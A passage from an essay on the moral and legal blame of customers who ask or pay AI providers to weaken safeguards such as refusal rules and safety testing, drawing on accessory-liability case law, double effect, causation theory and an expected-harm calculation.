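The products in both cases were illegal, so illegality alone does not explain the different outcomes. The charges also differed. Prosecutors accused Abuelhawa of helping with a sale, and the Court inferred from the way Congress had graded the penalties that it did not want buyers punished as helpers. The English customer was charged with asking for the crime, which is what ordering an illegal product amounts to. The exemption in England's 2007 Act is also narrower, covering people the offence exists to protect but not buyers in general. The cases are compatible if ordering something that is criminal to supply is always a request for a crime,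 but a legislature may choose to deal with the buyer in another way.

An ordinary order for an AI model is not a request for wrongdoing, because supplying the model is normally lawful. The subscriber asks for the product as it stands. If the provider does wrong by weakening a safeguard, that is a separate decision she did not request. The exception would be a model that is wrong to supply at all, such as one that a company sells expressly to write attack code for anyone who pays. A customer who orders that model requests wrongdoing by placing the order.

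Abuelhawa's defence does not suit a firm that requested an exception, though the firm might argue that an exception for one account needs an account to apply to, just as a sale needs a buyer. Millions of people buy access to models without asking anyone to change a rule, so the request is hardly a normal part of the purchase. Exempting drug buyers also made sense because Congress had set a separate penalty for them. Nobody has set one for firms that ask for unjustified exceptions, so the same exemption would mean they were not held responsible at all.

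### When the provider says no

Suppose the provider refuses a buyer's request to cut its eight weeks of cyberattack tests to four. It releases the model on schedule, fully tested, and the request harms nobody. Under both the Model Penal Code and the Serious Crime Act, a refused request for a crime is still an offence, and in England it generally carries the same maximum penalty as the crime requested. In Hawaii, the request is an offence even if the message never arrives.

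The Hawaii commentary gives two arguments against this rule. The crime depends on another person's free choice, and someone who asks another to commit it may be showing a reluctance that makes her less dangerous. The commentary also gives arguments for the rule, which are that people who recruit others can be cunning and that criminals who cooperate may be more dangerous than those who work alone. The drafters decided that the disposition of the person who asks is dangerous enough, and that her guilt should not depend on how the other person happens to respond.

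The point about reluctance is weak for AI buyers. The buyer approached the provider because only the provider could cut the tests, not because the buyer was reluctant to cut them itself.

A more serious objection is that a failed contribution wrongs nobody. Yeager discusses a version of it in *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity* (1996). The criminal law theorist George Fletcher held that acting to aid a crime is a social wrong only if the aid furthers the crime or strengthens the criminal's resolve. He thought a failed request was a greater threat than failed aid, but his reasoning is easy to extend to the refused buyer. The provider did its job, and the outsiders whom the tests protect are as safe as they were before.

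Yeager disagrees with Fletcher even about aid. He thinks the law should punish people who encourage a crime for taking an excessive risk with other people's safety, whether or not the encouragement has any effect. He does not claim that asking for a crime is the same as attempting it. If you ask a friend to try to score against Michael Jordan, you have not tried to score against him yourself.

The objection is right that a refused buyer has caused no harm, but it is less convincing about culpability. When the buyer sent its letter, it did not know the provider would refuse, and it had done everything on its side to get the tests cut. If another buyer sends the same letter for the same reasons to a weaker provider that agrees, the two buyers differ only in whom they wrote to. It is hard to see why the first deserves much less blame for asking.

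How the buyer asks can make a difference, though. A buyer that asks the provider's safety team for an exception, and accepts that the team may refuse, is less likely to get a bad one than a buyer that goes around the team to the head of sales. The second buyer has tried to avoid the people most likely to refuse, even if both buyers are refused in the end.

A buyer can also change its mind after making a request. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Criminal solicitation* statute, a person has a defence if she persuades the other not to commit the crime or otherwise prevents it, and does so out of a complete and voluntary change of heart. By that standard, the buyer would have to make sure that the provider kept the eight weeks, and withdrawing its letter would not be enough. The buyer also could not take credit if the provider refused by its own decision.

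If the subscriber leaves and the provider keeps its rule, she has not tried and failed to get the rule removed, because, like any ordinary buyer, she never asked. If she deserves any blame, it must be for what her purchase contributed or for what she knew when she made it.

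## Wanting the safeguard gone and merely knowing it may go

Suppose the subscriber knows, when she switches, that the competitor is loosening its safeguards to attract people like her. She then foresees much the same kind of result as the firm that wrote to its provider. But the firm wrote to get a rule switched off, while she only wants better answers for her twenty dollars. The firm acts with purpose, meaning in order to bring the result about, while she acts with knowledge, meaning aware that the result will or may follow. The neighbour who lent the grocer a ladder for the burglary acted with knowledge, and if he lent it because he wanted the burglary to succeed, he also acted with purpose.

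### Why accessory law asks for purpose

American judges often start from *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold forged banknotes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and police arrested Dorsey when he tried to spend them. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Peoni could easily have foreseen that Regno would sell them on, but Judge Learned Hand held that the likelihood of a crime does not make someone an accessory to it. An accessory must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and try by his action to make it succeed. Peoni had been paid and did not care who ended up with the notes. The US Supreme Court relied on Hand's test again in a 2025 opinion about gun makers (FindLaw, 2025).

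*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) gave knowledge more weight. At a marijuana sale, the buyer ran off without paying, and someone from the sellers' car shot at him. Prosecutors could not be sure that Rosemond had fired, so they argued that he had at least aided the use of the gun. The Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in an armed drug deal intends to aid it if he knows about the gun early enough to walk away. In a footnote, the justices left open the case of a gun dealer who knows what a criminal buyer will do but doesn't care. The informed subscriber is more like that dealer than like Rosemond.

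English judges used to accept even less than knowledge. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes *R v Hyde*, in which three men beat another man to death and nobody could prove who had struck the fatal blow. The court held that all three could be guilty of murder if they had realised that one of them might deliberately kill or seriously injure the victim. The UK's highest court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee had shouted encouragement to a friend, who then stabbed a man to death. The judges held that the jury must find an intention to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intention. They did not go as far as Hand, because someone who hands a criminal a weapon in order to help him can still be guilty without caring whether he uses it.

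Kadish identifies three reasons why the law requires intention. First, a court convicts an accomplice of the principal's crime, so the accomplice ought to be about as culpable as the principal. He imagines a bedridden employee who gives a burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. The employee knows that the burglar may come back to steal. He has taken a bad risk, but he did not intend to take part in a burglary. Second, people would hesitate over lawful business if they were liable for any crime that someone else might commit as a result. Third, the law reflects an individualist ethic, which holds that what other people freely do is their responsibility unless you make it yours by intentionally helping.

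### Companies that knew and carried on

The worry about lawful business has dominated a recent series of American cases against companies. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had earned advertising revenue from its posts.

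The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the companies dealt with ISIS at arm's length, much as they did with everyone else. Their algorithms matched any content with whoever was likely to view it, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used their platforms to plan the attack. That left only their failure to remove ISIS, which the Court called passive.

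Under the Court's approach, weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance must be offset by strong evidence of the other. The more remote a defendant's help is from the wrong, the more a court should demand proof that the help was intentional. Close involvement can also make up for ignorance of the details. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the case that Congress had told courts to follow, a woman who had kept the books for her partner's burglary business for years was liable for a killing he committed during one burglary, although she had not known about that burglary in advance.

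Mexico's government brought a similar claim against seven American gun makers. A federal statute shields the industry from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, but not if a maker knowingly violates a gun law, for example by aiding a dealer's illegal sale. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers, declined to restrict bulk sales, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels. Colt, for instance, sold a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata on it.

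In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The justices had little doubt that some dealers made illegal sales and that the gun makers knew it. But Mexico had not named the dealers, and the makers sold only to distributors, so the Court saw indifference rather than help. It also reasoned that the Zapata pistol might appeal to law-abiding customers too. The opinion, as FindLaw reproduces it, contrasts the makers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), which was guilty of joining a doctor's illegal trade in morphine. The pharmacy knew the doctor was breaking the law and "actively stimulated" his unusually large purchases.

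*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, went further in protecting companies that know what their customers are doing. Music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, relying on more than 163,000 notices of customers' piracy (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees but cut off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable, because a company contributes to copyright infringement only if it affirmatively induces the infringement or provides a service tailored to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that for over 50 years appeals courts had based liability on knowledge combined with a material contribution, a standard that the seven-justice majority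 seems to have rejected.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow and would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. The law firm Procopio explains that on her approach a court could infer intent from knowledge if the company knew specifically enough whom it was helping and how. Cox lacked that knowledge because the notices identified internet connections, not the people using them. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would protect a provider even if a customer announced that he meant to pirate music. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this but reply that the same is true of the power company and of a shop that sells network cables.

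The reply is persuasive about electricity, which everyone needs and nobody could sensibly supply only to honest people. It is less persuasive about blame, because most people would think worse of a shopkeeper who heard the announcement and sold the cable anyway, even if they agreed that no court should punish him.

In *Hikma v. Amarin*, decided unanimously on June 4, 2026, a company sold a generic version of a heart drug. A rival that still held a patent on one use of the drug accused the company of encouraging doctors to prescribe the generic for that use. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) reports that the Court required affirmative steps that clearly encourage infringement. The encouragement may be implicit, but ordinary sales activity is not enough. Lower courts had been asking whether doctors could read a company's statements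 as instructions to infringe, and the justices told them to ask whether the company had actively encouraged infringement.

Some of these results depend heavily on particular statutes, such as the one Congress passed to protect gun makers. In *Cisco v. Doe*, decided later in June 2026, members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of aiding China's abuses by developing surveillance technology. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), the Court held that the two statutes the plaintiffs relied on gave them no right to sue for aiding and abetting. The Court therefore did not decide what an accessory must know or want.

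### When the customer is the suspected accessory

The companies in these cases were sellers suspected of being accessories, and the suspected principals were among their customers or their customers' customers. With AI safeguards, the seller is the suspected principal and the customer is the suspected accessory. Only some of the reasons for protecting commerce also apply to customers.

Twitter had too many users to investigate them all, and a gun maker does not deal directly with the shops that sell its guns. The firm that wants the refusal rule switched off has one provider and has written one letter. It would only have to think about its own request, not police strangers. The subscriber has a better claim to protection, because if she had to answer for the safety decisions of every company she buys from, she would need to investigate her bank, her phone company and the maker of her car.

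A customer also contributes differently from a supplier. A pharmacy supplies the morphine that the doctor resells, but a provider can turn off its own filter without supplies from its customer, who instead contributes money or a reason to act. The firm's letter asks for the rule to be switched off, so it is an affirmative step of the kind the Court required in *Cox* and *Hikma*. The closest equivalent to a service tailored to infringement would be a contract under which the customer pays only for access without the safeguard.

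The subscriber acts when she pays, so she is not passive in the way Twitter was. But she treats the competitor as she would any other supplier. Its managers may well interpret her subscription as support for fewer refusals. If the reasoning in *Hikma* applies to customers, their interpretation does not make her an inducer, because she did not set out to encourage anything. The director who hoped for "some flexibility" is in a different position, because under *Hikma* encouragement can be implicit.

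### Is the removal a means or a side effect?

The firm can say that it only wanted a model that writes working code, and that losing the safeguard was an unfortunate consequence. This defence resembles the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine holds that a person can permissibly cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm.

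In the standard illustration, one bomber pilot bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that people living nearby will die. Another bombs the same number of people in their homes to frighten their government into surrender. The deaths are a side effect of the first pilot's plan but a means in the second's, so if everyone on the ground somehow survived, the first pilot would still have succeeded and the second would have failed.

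By this test, the harm and the risk of harm are side effects of the firm's plan. The plan would still work if no thief ever used the firm's account to attack a hospital, and the managers would presumably be relieved. Removing the rule is a means, because the plan would fail if the provider agreed to the request but the model still refused to write attack code.

The firm might insist that it wants only the function, and that removing the safeguard is a side effect. Philippa Foot discussed a similar claim in a 1967 article on abortion and double effect. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the people behind him, who have a stick of dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous because the two events are far too close to separate. The firm's position is even harder to defend, because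 saying that a model writes attack code whenever the firm asks is the same as saying that it has no working refusal rule for the firm.

Other safeguards are easier to separate from the function the buyer wants. Suppose a buyer complains that the model is slow, and the provider speeds it up by turning off abuse monitoring. If the buyer asked only for speed, it would have been equally happy with better hardware, and the loss of monitoring is a side effect. If it asked the provider to turn monitoring off to gain speed, it chose the removal as a means. A buyer that wants nobody to see what it types wants the monitoring gone regardless of speed.

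A buyer that requests an earlier release may or may not intend the provider to cut its safety tests. It does if it asks for the cut, but not if it asks for the model in four weeks and believes that the provider can finish its cyberattack tests by then. A buyer that mentions only the date, but knows that the provider can meet it only by cutting the tests, is harder to classify. It could say that cutting the tests is not part of its plan, but the plan cannot work without the cut.

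Even where the removal is a means, the firm can also reply that it did not intend harm, and that double effect is mainly a doctrine about intending harm. The firm wanted a rule gone, which is not an evil thing to want.

Accessory law does not require a desire for harm. Gye, the theatre manager who lured away Lumley's singer, presumably wanted her on his own stage whether or not Lumley lost money. His liability depended on whether he had knowingly procured a breach of her contract. Kadish quotes a 1989 draft criminal code for England that makes the same division. An accessory had to intend to bring about or assist the principal's act, but only had to know the circumstances that made it criminal, or be reckless about them if recklessness was enough for the principal. On this model, the firm's purpose must include switching off the rule, but it need only know of the danger or be reckless about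 it.

The firm would be at fault even if the removal were only a side effect, because its engineers' annoyance would be too weak a reason to put a hospital at risk.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) helps to explain why wanting the removal could make someone worse than a person who foresees it and goes ahead. Bratman points out that a person who intends something adjusts her behaviour to achieve it. If the residents move, the terror bomber will change course to follow them, but the other pilot will not. Likewise, if the provider hesitates, the firm will telephone, answer objections and perhaps improve its offer until the provider lifts the rule. The informed subscriber does nothing to keep the competitor's safeguards off, and she would be content if the competitor restored them and still gave her good answers.

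Some philosophers deny that intentions have much to do with whether an act is permissible. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intentions matter mainly for what an act reveals about the person's attitude to others, and therefore for blame. His view does not excuse the firm, because culpability is a matter of blame. But a person can have a bad attitude without having a bad purpose. If the firm cares about its deadline and not at all about the hospital, it is to blame for that indifference, and the subscriber might be just as indifferent.

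### What a request shows about the buyer's knowledge

A buyer's intent to have a rule removed matters little if the buyer did not know that removing it was dangerous. English civil law is clear about this. Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra were directors of a company that sold clothes with "santa monica polo club" logos. The logos infringed the trade marks of Lifestyle Equities, which had a "beverly hills polo club" brand. A company can infringe a trade mark unknowingly, and the lower courts held that its directors could be liable even if they too were unaware of the infringement.

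The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, holding that a person who causes someone else to do a wrongful act is jointly liable only if she knows the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even where the principal is liable without fault. *The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025) defends requiring more of the accessory on the ground that she has not herself committed every element of the wrong. The paper also argues that accessories should have a general defence of justification. That could protect a hospital under attack that urges a provider to skip a promised identity check so that its security team can start work at once.

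The judges did not list all the essential facts. Hogarth Chambers' *Supreme Court says accessory liability for strict liability torts requires knowledge* (2024) suggests that, for one common kind of trade mark infringement, the accessory must at least know that the mark is registered and that the copied sign is likely to confuse people. By analogy, the essential facts about a wrongful safeguard exception would be that the safeguard exists, that lifting it endangers other people, and that nothing adequate will replace it.

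A request usually proves that the buyer knew about the safeguard, since the firm could not have named a rule it had never heard of. Often it also shows that the buyer knew what the safeguard was for, because the purpose of a rule against writing attack code is fairly obvious. The firm's letter is better evidence of knowledge than the 163,000 notices in *Cox*, because the firm wrote and signed the letter itself, while other people wrote the notices and did not identify who was at the keyboard.

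The letter is much less informative about whether the remaining protection is adequate. The provider has the test results and the records of past misuse, and the firm may have seen neither. The firm can fairly say that it asked an expert for a decision and relied on the answer. But the answer came after the letter, so it can't show what the firm believed when it wrote. If the firm offered a bigger contract along with the request, the provider's agreement is also weaker evidence that the exception was safe.

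Later letters can reveal more. Suppose the provider replies that it keeps the rule because thieves have repeatedly used stolen passwords to get attack code from similar accounts, and it has no other way to stop them. If the firm then doubles its offer, it can no longer claim that it didn't know the risk. At the other extreme, a customer who complains once about an odd refusal may not know that there is a rule and may think she is reporting a bug.

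Buyers can also avoid learning inconvenient facts. Edwin Coe's *Supreme Court clarifies ‘knowledge’ requisite to establish accessory liability* notes that, in the English case, turning a blind eye to the essential facts counts as knowing them. American patent law has a precise version of this rule. Ochoa explains that, under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind if she believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely knowing of a substantial risk is not enough. A firm would meet this test if its lawyers told its engineers not to open the provider's risk report until the exception was signed, but not if it simply never thought about the report, even if that was careless.

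Keeping quiet about a known danger leaves less proof of a buyer's culpability but does not reduce it. This answers the objection that treating a letter as evidence of knowledge punishes candour. On that objection, a well-advised buyer will write nothing and take its business elsewhere, and the provider will learn less about its mistaken refusals. But because a buyer can know the danger without writing about it, an ordinary buyer can have as much notice as a soliciting one. A security specialist might study two providers' published test results and switch to the less careful one because it refuses less, while understanding the danger better than the firm's managers do.

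### Blame without purpose

Kadish asks why knowledge of a risk should not be enough. A driver who consciously takes a serious and unjustified risk and kills someone is guilty of manslaughter, whether or not he wanted anyone to die. Yet a person who recklessly helps someone else do the same thing generally can't be convicted.

Kadish's main example is a father who lends his son the car keys to buy petrol. The father knows his son has barely learned to drive and takes wild risks, and the son goes for a joyride and kills someone. The legal scholar Glanville Williams had objected, about a milder version of the story, that the father was reckless only with his keys, while the crime was reckless driving. Kadish replies that an accomplice never performs the principal's act and needs only an equivalent degree of culpability. The father disregarded the same danger to other people's lives when he handed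 over the keys as his son did at the wheel.

Kadish limits the argument to wrongs that a principal can commit recklessly. The coach of a shooting team who ignores the risk that a student will commit murder is not a murderer, because murder requires an intention she lacks. This limit matters little for AI safeguards, because a provider that wrongly lifts one rarely wants anyone to suffer. It typically does wrong by exposing people to a risk it cannot justify, so a buyer who disregards the same risk is at fault in the same way.

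Kadish uses a demanding definition of recklessness, taken from the Model Penal Code. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A taxi driver who vaguely suspects a passenger of planning a crime is not reckless, but one who is aware of an obvious and serious risk of it might be. Kadish thinks this standard would not paralyse everyday business, because people already live with it for harms they cause directly.

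The firm is reckless if it knows that thieves have been stealing passwords and still presses for the exception to save its engineers time. This holds whether or not its purpose of removing the rule counts against it.

Even hypothetically, the informed subscriber is much harder to convict. She knows there is a risk, but to be liable she would also have to make an appreciable difference to it by subscribing. Kadish accepts that trivial help to a wrongdoer should not count, and gives the example of showing an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt. He would borrow a requirement from an early draft of the Model Penal Code that the help substantially facilitate the crime. One twenty-dollar subscription seems similarly trivial, unless she can somehow be held responsible for what a million subscribers do together. She also has a decent justification, because she uses the model for ordinary, useful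 things.

The answer can change when a buyer has more money and information than an ordinary one. Suppose an insurer spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI models. It reads in a provider's risk report that the provider is releasing a new model before it has finished testing it for cyberattacks, in order to win large accounts. The insurer could easily wait a month, but it signs up on the first day, without asking the provider for anything. It isn't trying to shorten any tests, but it knowingly rewards the provider for shortening them and gains very little by doing so. If enough money is at stake to influence the provider, it seems fair to call the insurer reckless.

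The insurer's best defence is that the provider freely chose to release the model. This defence rests on the individualist ethic, which Kadish considers the real force behind the law's insistence on intention. He admits that the ethic is deeply ingrained, but he does not find it convincing on reflection. We don't excuse a driver with bald tyres because the accident also needed rain and a sudden frost. Why should it matter so much that another cause was a person? He suspects the answer has more to do with human evolution than with reason.

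Still, he does not recommend a general crime of reckless complicity, because he thinks Americans already overuse the criminal law. That is a good reason not to prosecute insurers and subscribers, but it has little bearing on whether they deserve criticism.

A few laws already grade helpers by their state of mind. Many American states require an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping, but some of them also have a lesser offence called criminal facilitation. In New York it covers anyone who gives a person the means or opportunity to commit a crime while "believing it probable" that the person intends to commit one. An English court made a related distinction in 1991, after a woman laced a man's tonic water with vodka so that he would have to stay the night. She meant to tell him, but he left before she could and drove home drunk. The court said that procuring his offence required an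 intention that he commit it, but suggested that recklessness might be enough for aiding and abetting. Kadish thought the suggestion defensible in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with *Jogee*.

These laws suggest that purpose makes a person more culpable when other things are equal, and that a helper without it may still be to blame. But other things are often unequal. A dentist whose model won't discuss doses of anaesthetic might assume that it is malfunctioning and ask the provider to switch off the refusal. She wants a safeguard gone, and if the provider wrongly lifts the whole rule on dangerous drugs for her account, it does so at her request. The insurer doesn't want a safeguard gone and asks for nothing. Yet it is hard to believe that the dentist is more culpable than the insurer.

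## How much a request changes the provider's decision

The insurer could influence the provider much more than the dentist could. An order worth tens of millions of dollars gives the provider a strong reason to cut the next round of tests short too, whereas it can easily ignore a dentist. But after reading the insurer's letter, the provider's managers weigh the risk against the revenue and make a decision they could have made differently, so it isn't obvious in what sense the insurer caused it.

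English judges have sometimes held that nobody causes another person's free choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for a drug user, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the injection, because the user was an informed adult who decided for himself. If that principle always applied, the firm would not have caused the provider's decision by sending its letter.

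### Reasons, influence and causes

The judges relied partly on *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's study of how lawyers and ordinary speakers use the idea of a cause. Their general rule is that we stop tracing consequences back to a person once someone else's voluntary act intervenes. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with a forest fire. If a breeze spreads the flames, we still blame the person who started the fire, because the breeze is only part of the circumstances. But if a second person pours petrol on the flames, that act counts as an intervention.

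Hart and Honoré still considered the wholesaler relevant to the burglary. They treated giving someone a reason to act as a separate kind of relation. The grocer broke in because the wholesaler paid him, but this doesn't imply a general law, since another grocer might have refused the money. The relation holds if the grocer understood the offer, acted at least partly because of it, and decided on the burglary only after hearing it. Normally, the wholesaler must also have intended the burglary. The firm's letter meets these conditions unless the provider had decided to drop the rule before the letter came.

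Kadish argued in his 1985 article on complicity that an accomplice influences the principal's will without causing the act, because a free agent may always choose otherwise, however strong the inducement. On this view, the law needs separate rules for accomplices because the ordinary rules of causation don't apply to them.

In *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Du Bois-Pedain (2021) doubts that the courts apply this picture of free choice. In one case, a police officer fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The officer's act was voluntary enough for civil liability in negligence, yet it did not relieve the suspect of criminal responsibility for the death. She also finds it strange to treat an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice. She argues that accessories can have a causal influence and still deserve their own rules.

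A provider decides more freely than an addict does, because it has lawyers, a safety team and usually weeks to reply. The possible loss of a large account puts pressure on the provider, but seldom enough to make its decision unfree.

Gardner sees no conflict between the provider's freedom and the firm's causal role. If you pay a hitman to kill an enemy, he argues, the killing is a straightforward consequence of the payment. The hitman might change his mind after you give the go-ahead, but the wind might also change after you throw a ball. You still haven't killed anyone, because you can't kill through another killer. The hitman can therefore be responsible for the killing while you are responsible for procuring it.

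Gardner also separates inducing a wrong from assisting one. If you induce a wrong, the wrongdoer would not have committed it without you. If you lend tools to a burglar who would have got in anyway, you are only assisting him, but you are still complicit as long as the tools helped. Gardner counts help that has no effect as a failed attempt at complicity, though it may still be wrong.

### Moore's objection

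The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that taking causation seriously leaves little room for accomplices as a separate category. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, sets out this objection and answers it. Moore holds that causation is transitive. On this view, if the firm causes the provider to drop the rule, and dropping the rule causes an attack on a hospital, the firm causes the attack and is itself a principal. Causes can be more or less substantial, but Moore recognises no separate kind of causing for people who act through others. He suspects that anyone who insists on one imagines that human choices are exempt from causal laws.

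Gardner replies that a person can contribute causally to something not only by causing it but also by procuring, occasioning or allowing it. He accepts that a contribution to a contribution is itself a contribution, so the firm does contribute to the attack. But its contribution is indirect, because it works through a decision that the provider must answer for. Calling it indirect assumes only that people act for reasons and answer for what they do. Gardner denies that it also assumes any exemption from causation.

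Gardner seems to be right that the provider must justify dropping the rule while the firm must justify asking. But that doesn't help much in comparing one buyer with another. The firm and the subscriber both contribute indirectly, through the provider's decision. Any causal difference between them may well be one of degree, which Moore allows.

### Procuring and encouraging in English law

In *The Contribution of Complicity* (2022), Dyson proposes a stricter causal test for procuring a crime than for encouraging or assisting it. To procure a crime, a person would have to be a but-for cause of it, meaning that the crime would not have happened without her. In 1975, the Court of Appeal defined procuring as producing something "by endeavour", in a case about a man who laced a friend's drink before the friend drove home.

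A person can be liable for encouraging a crime without having caused it. In *R v Calhaem* (1985), a woman hired a man to kill another woman. He decided only to fake an attempt, but panicked when the victim raised the alarm, and killed her. The Court of Appeal held that the woman who hired him was liable for counselling murder even if her counselling had not caused the killing. There must still be some connection between the encouragement and the crime. Later judges gave the example of an unposted letter urging a crime, which encourages nobody unless the criminal happens to find and read it.

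Dyson finds this too vague. He proposes that encouragement or assistance should count only if it makes a significant contribution to the crime. He presents this as a step judges could take, not as settled law.

In *R v Hussain* (2023), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the prosecution had to prove a "measurable contribution" to the crime. The defendant, Fiaz, had waited in or near a car while someone else went into a flat and fatally stabbed a drug dealer. His lawyer based the argument on Dyson's article. According to *Does complicity require a measurable contribution?* (Krebs, 2023), the judges replied that the prosecution need not prove a causal link, and that the proposed test only restated the existing requirement of assistance or encouragement. Krebs thinks they dismissed the argument too quickly. If a jury can infer from Fiaz's presence that he meant to help, and then treat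 the same presence as the help, very little is left of the requirement that he did something.

By these standards, the firm procured the provider's decision only if the provider would otherwise have kept the rule. It may have encouraged the decision even if the provider would have dropped the rule anyway. If nobody opened the firm's letter, the firm neither procured nor encouraged the decision.

### Influence without a request

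In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg describes a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Mouzone murdered Omar's partner, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer knows the truth and tells Omar, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar freely decides to take revenge and shoots Mouzone dead.

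Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer fires the gun himself, again with a 0.8 probability of killing Mouzone. He argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, because Stringer intended the death, foresaw roughly how it would happen, and brought it about in that way. Omar is also to blame, but his guilt does not lessen Stringer's.

One objection is that Stringer has much less control over Omar than over a gun. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that what matters is whether Stringer could foresee the result, and that someone who knows Omar well may predict him better than a poor marksman can predict his own shot.

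Blomberg says that every legal system he knows of would let Stringer off for telling the truth. He may be wrong about England, where Stringer's remark could count as intentional encouragement under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act. But his explanation for legal caution is plausible. Courts judge after the event and can't easily tell what a speaker foresaw, and a true statement usually isn't evidence of what the speaker was trying to do in the way that an order, a threat or a lie is.

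A buyer can do something similar. Suppose a director at the firm truthfully tells the provider's head of sales over lunch that a competitor has dropped its rule against attack code and is winning customers as a result. She asks for nothing and doesn't hint at her own contract. But she wants the provider to drop its own rule, and she knows that the head of sales will take the news straight to the chief executive and probably persuade him or her to do so. If the provider then drops the rule, she seems no less to blame than a director who wrote a letter.

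So a request is not necessary for this kind of blame. The director and the letter writer both have an aim and a good idea of how the provider will respond. The subscriber's cancellation also gives the provider true information, but she lacks the aim. However, Blomberg suggests that someone who recklessly brings about another person's wrong can be responsible for it, though less than fully to blame, which would leave room to criticise the insurer.

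### Putting a number on a request

Whatever we call the firm's influence, we can ask how much difference it was likely to make. A simple measure is

C = Δp × H

where Δp is the rise in the probability that the provider drops the safeguard, and H is the expected harm if it does, over and above the harm to expect if it doesn't. C is then the expected harm that the request adds.

To make the firm's request comparable to the subscribers' demand, suppose the firm asks the provider to drop the refusal rule for everyone, not just for its own account. The figures are invented. Ordinary demand has already brought the probability that the provider will drop the rule to 0.50. The firm's request raises it to 0.70, so Δp is 0.20. If H is 1,000 units of harm, then C = Δp × H = 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 units.

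Now suppose the provider does drop the rule. Imagine a hundred providers in this position, and assume that the letter never makes a provider keep a rule it would otherwise have dropped. After receiving the letter, 70 of them drop the rule, but 50 of those would have dropped it anyway. The letter was therefore a but-for cause in only 20 of the 70 cases, or about 29%. A court could not find that the firm had procured the decision, even on the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet adding 200 units of expected harm is serious, and a strict but-for test would in this case fail to capture most of what was wrong with sending the letter.

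The measure depends heavily on what other people are doing. If ordinary demand had already brought the probability to 0.95, no letter could add more than 0.05, and C could not exceed 50. If the provider would have dropped the rule a year later anyway, H should include only the extra harm from dropping it a year early. Δp can also be negative, for example when a clumsy request alerts the safety team to a weakness and the provider tightens the rule.

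Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but some evidence can help estimate them. An internal plan to drop the rule, dated a month before the letter, would suggest that Δp was small. If the provider had refused several similar requests and changed its mind only when its largest customer wrote, Δp was probably large.

C measures expected harm. How much blame the firm deserves depends instead on the figures it believed, or should have believed, when it made the request. A firm that reasonably thought the rule was obsolete, and so estimated H to be near zero, may deserve little blame even if the true value of C was 200.

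### "Someone else would have asked"

The firm may say that its letter made no difference because a rival would have sent the same one. Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that otherwise someone else would take it. Glover thought the excuse deserved a proper answer. If only consequences matter, and the next applicant would do the same work equally well, turning down the job prevents nothing directly. But refusing may have side effects, such as influencing other people, and any calculation of the consequences has to include them.

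The excuse can lower C, but only to the extent that it is true. Suppose the rival had a 60% chance of writing if the firm did not, its letter would have had the same effect, and it will not write now that the firm has. Without the firm's letter, the probability that the provider drops the rule is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. The firm's letter raises this by 0.08, to 0.70, so C falls from 200 to 80. C would fall to zero only if the rival had been certain to write.

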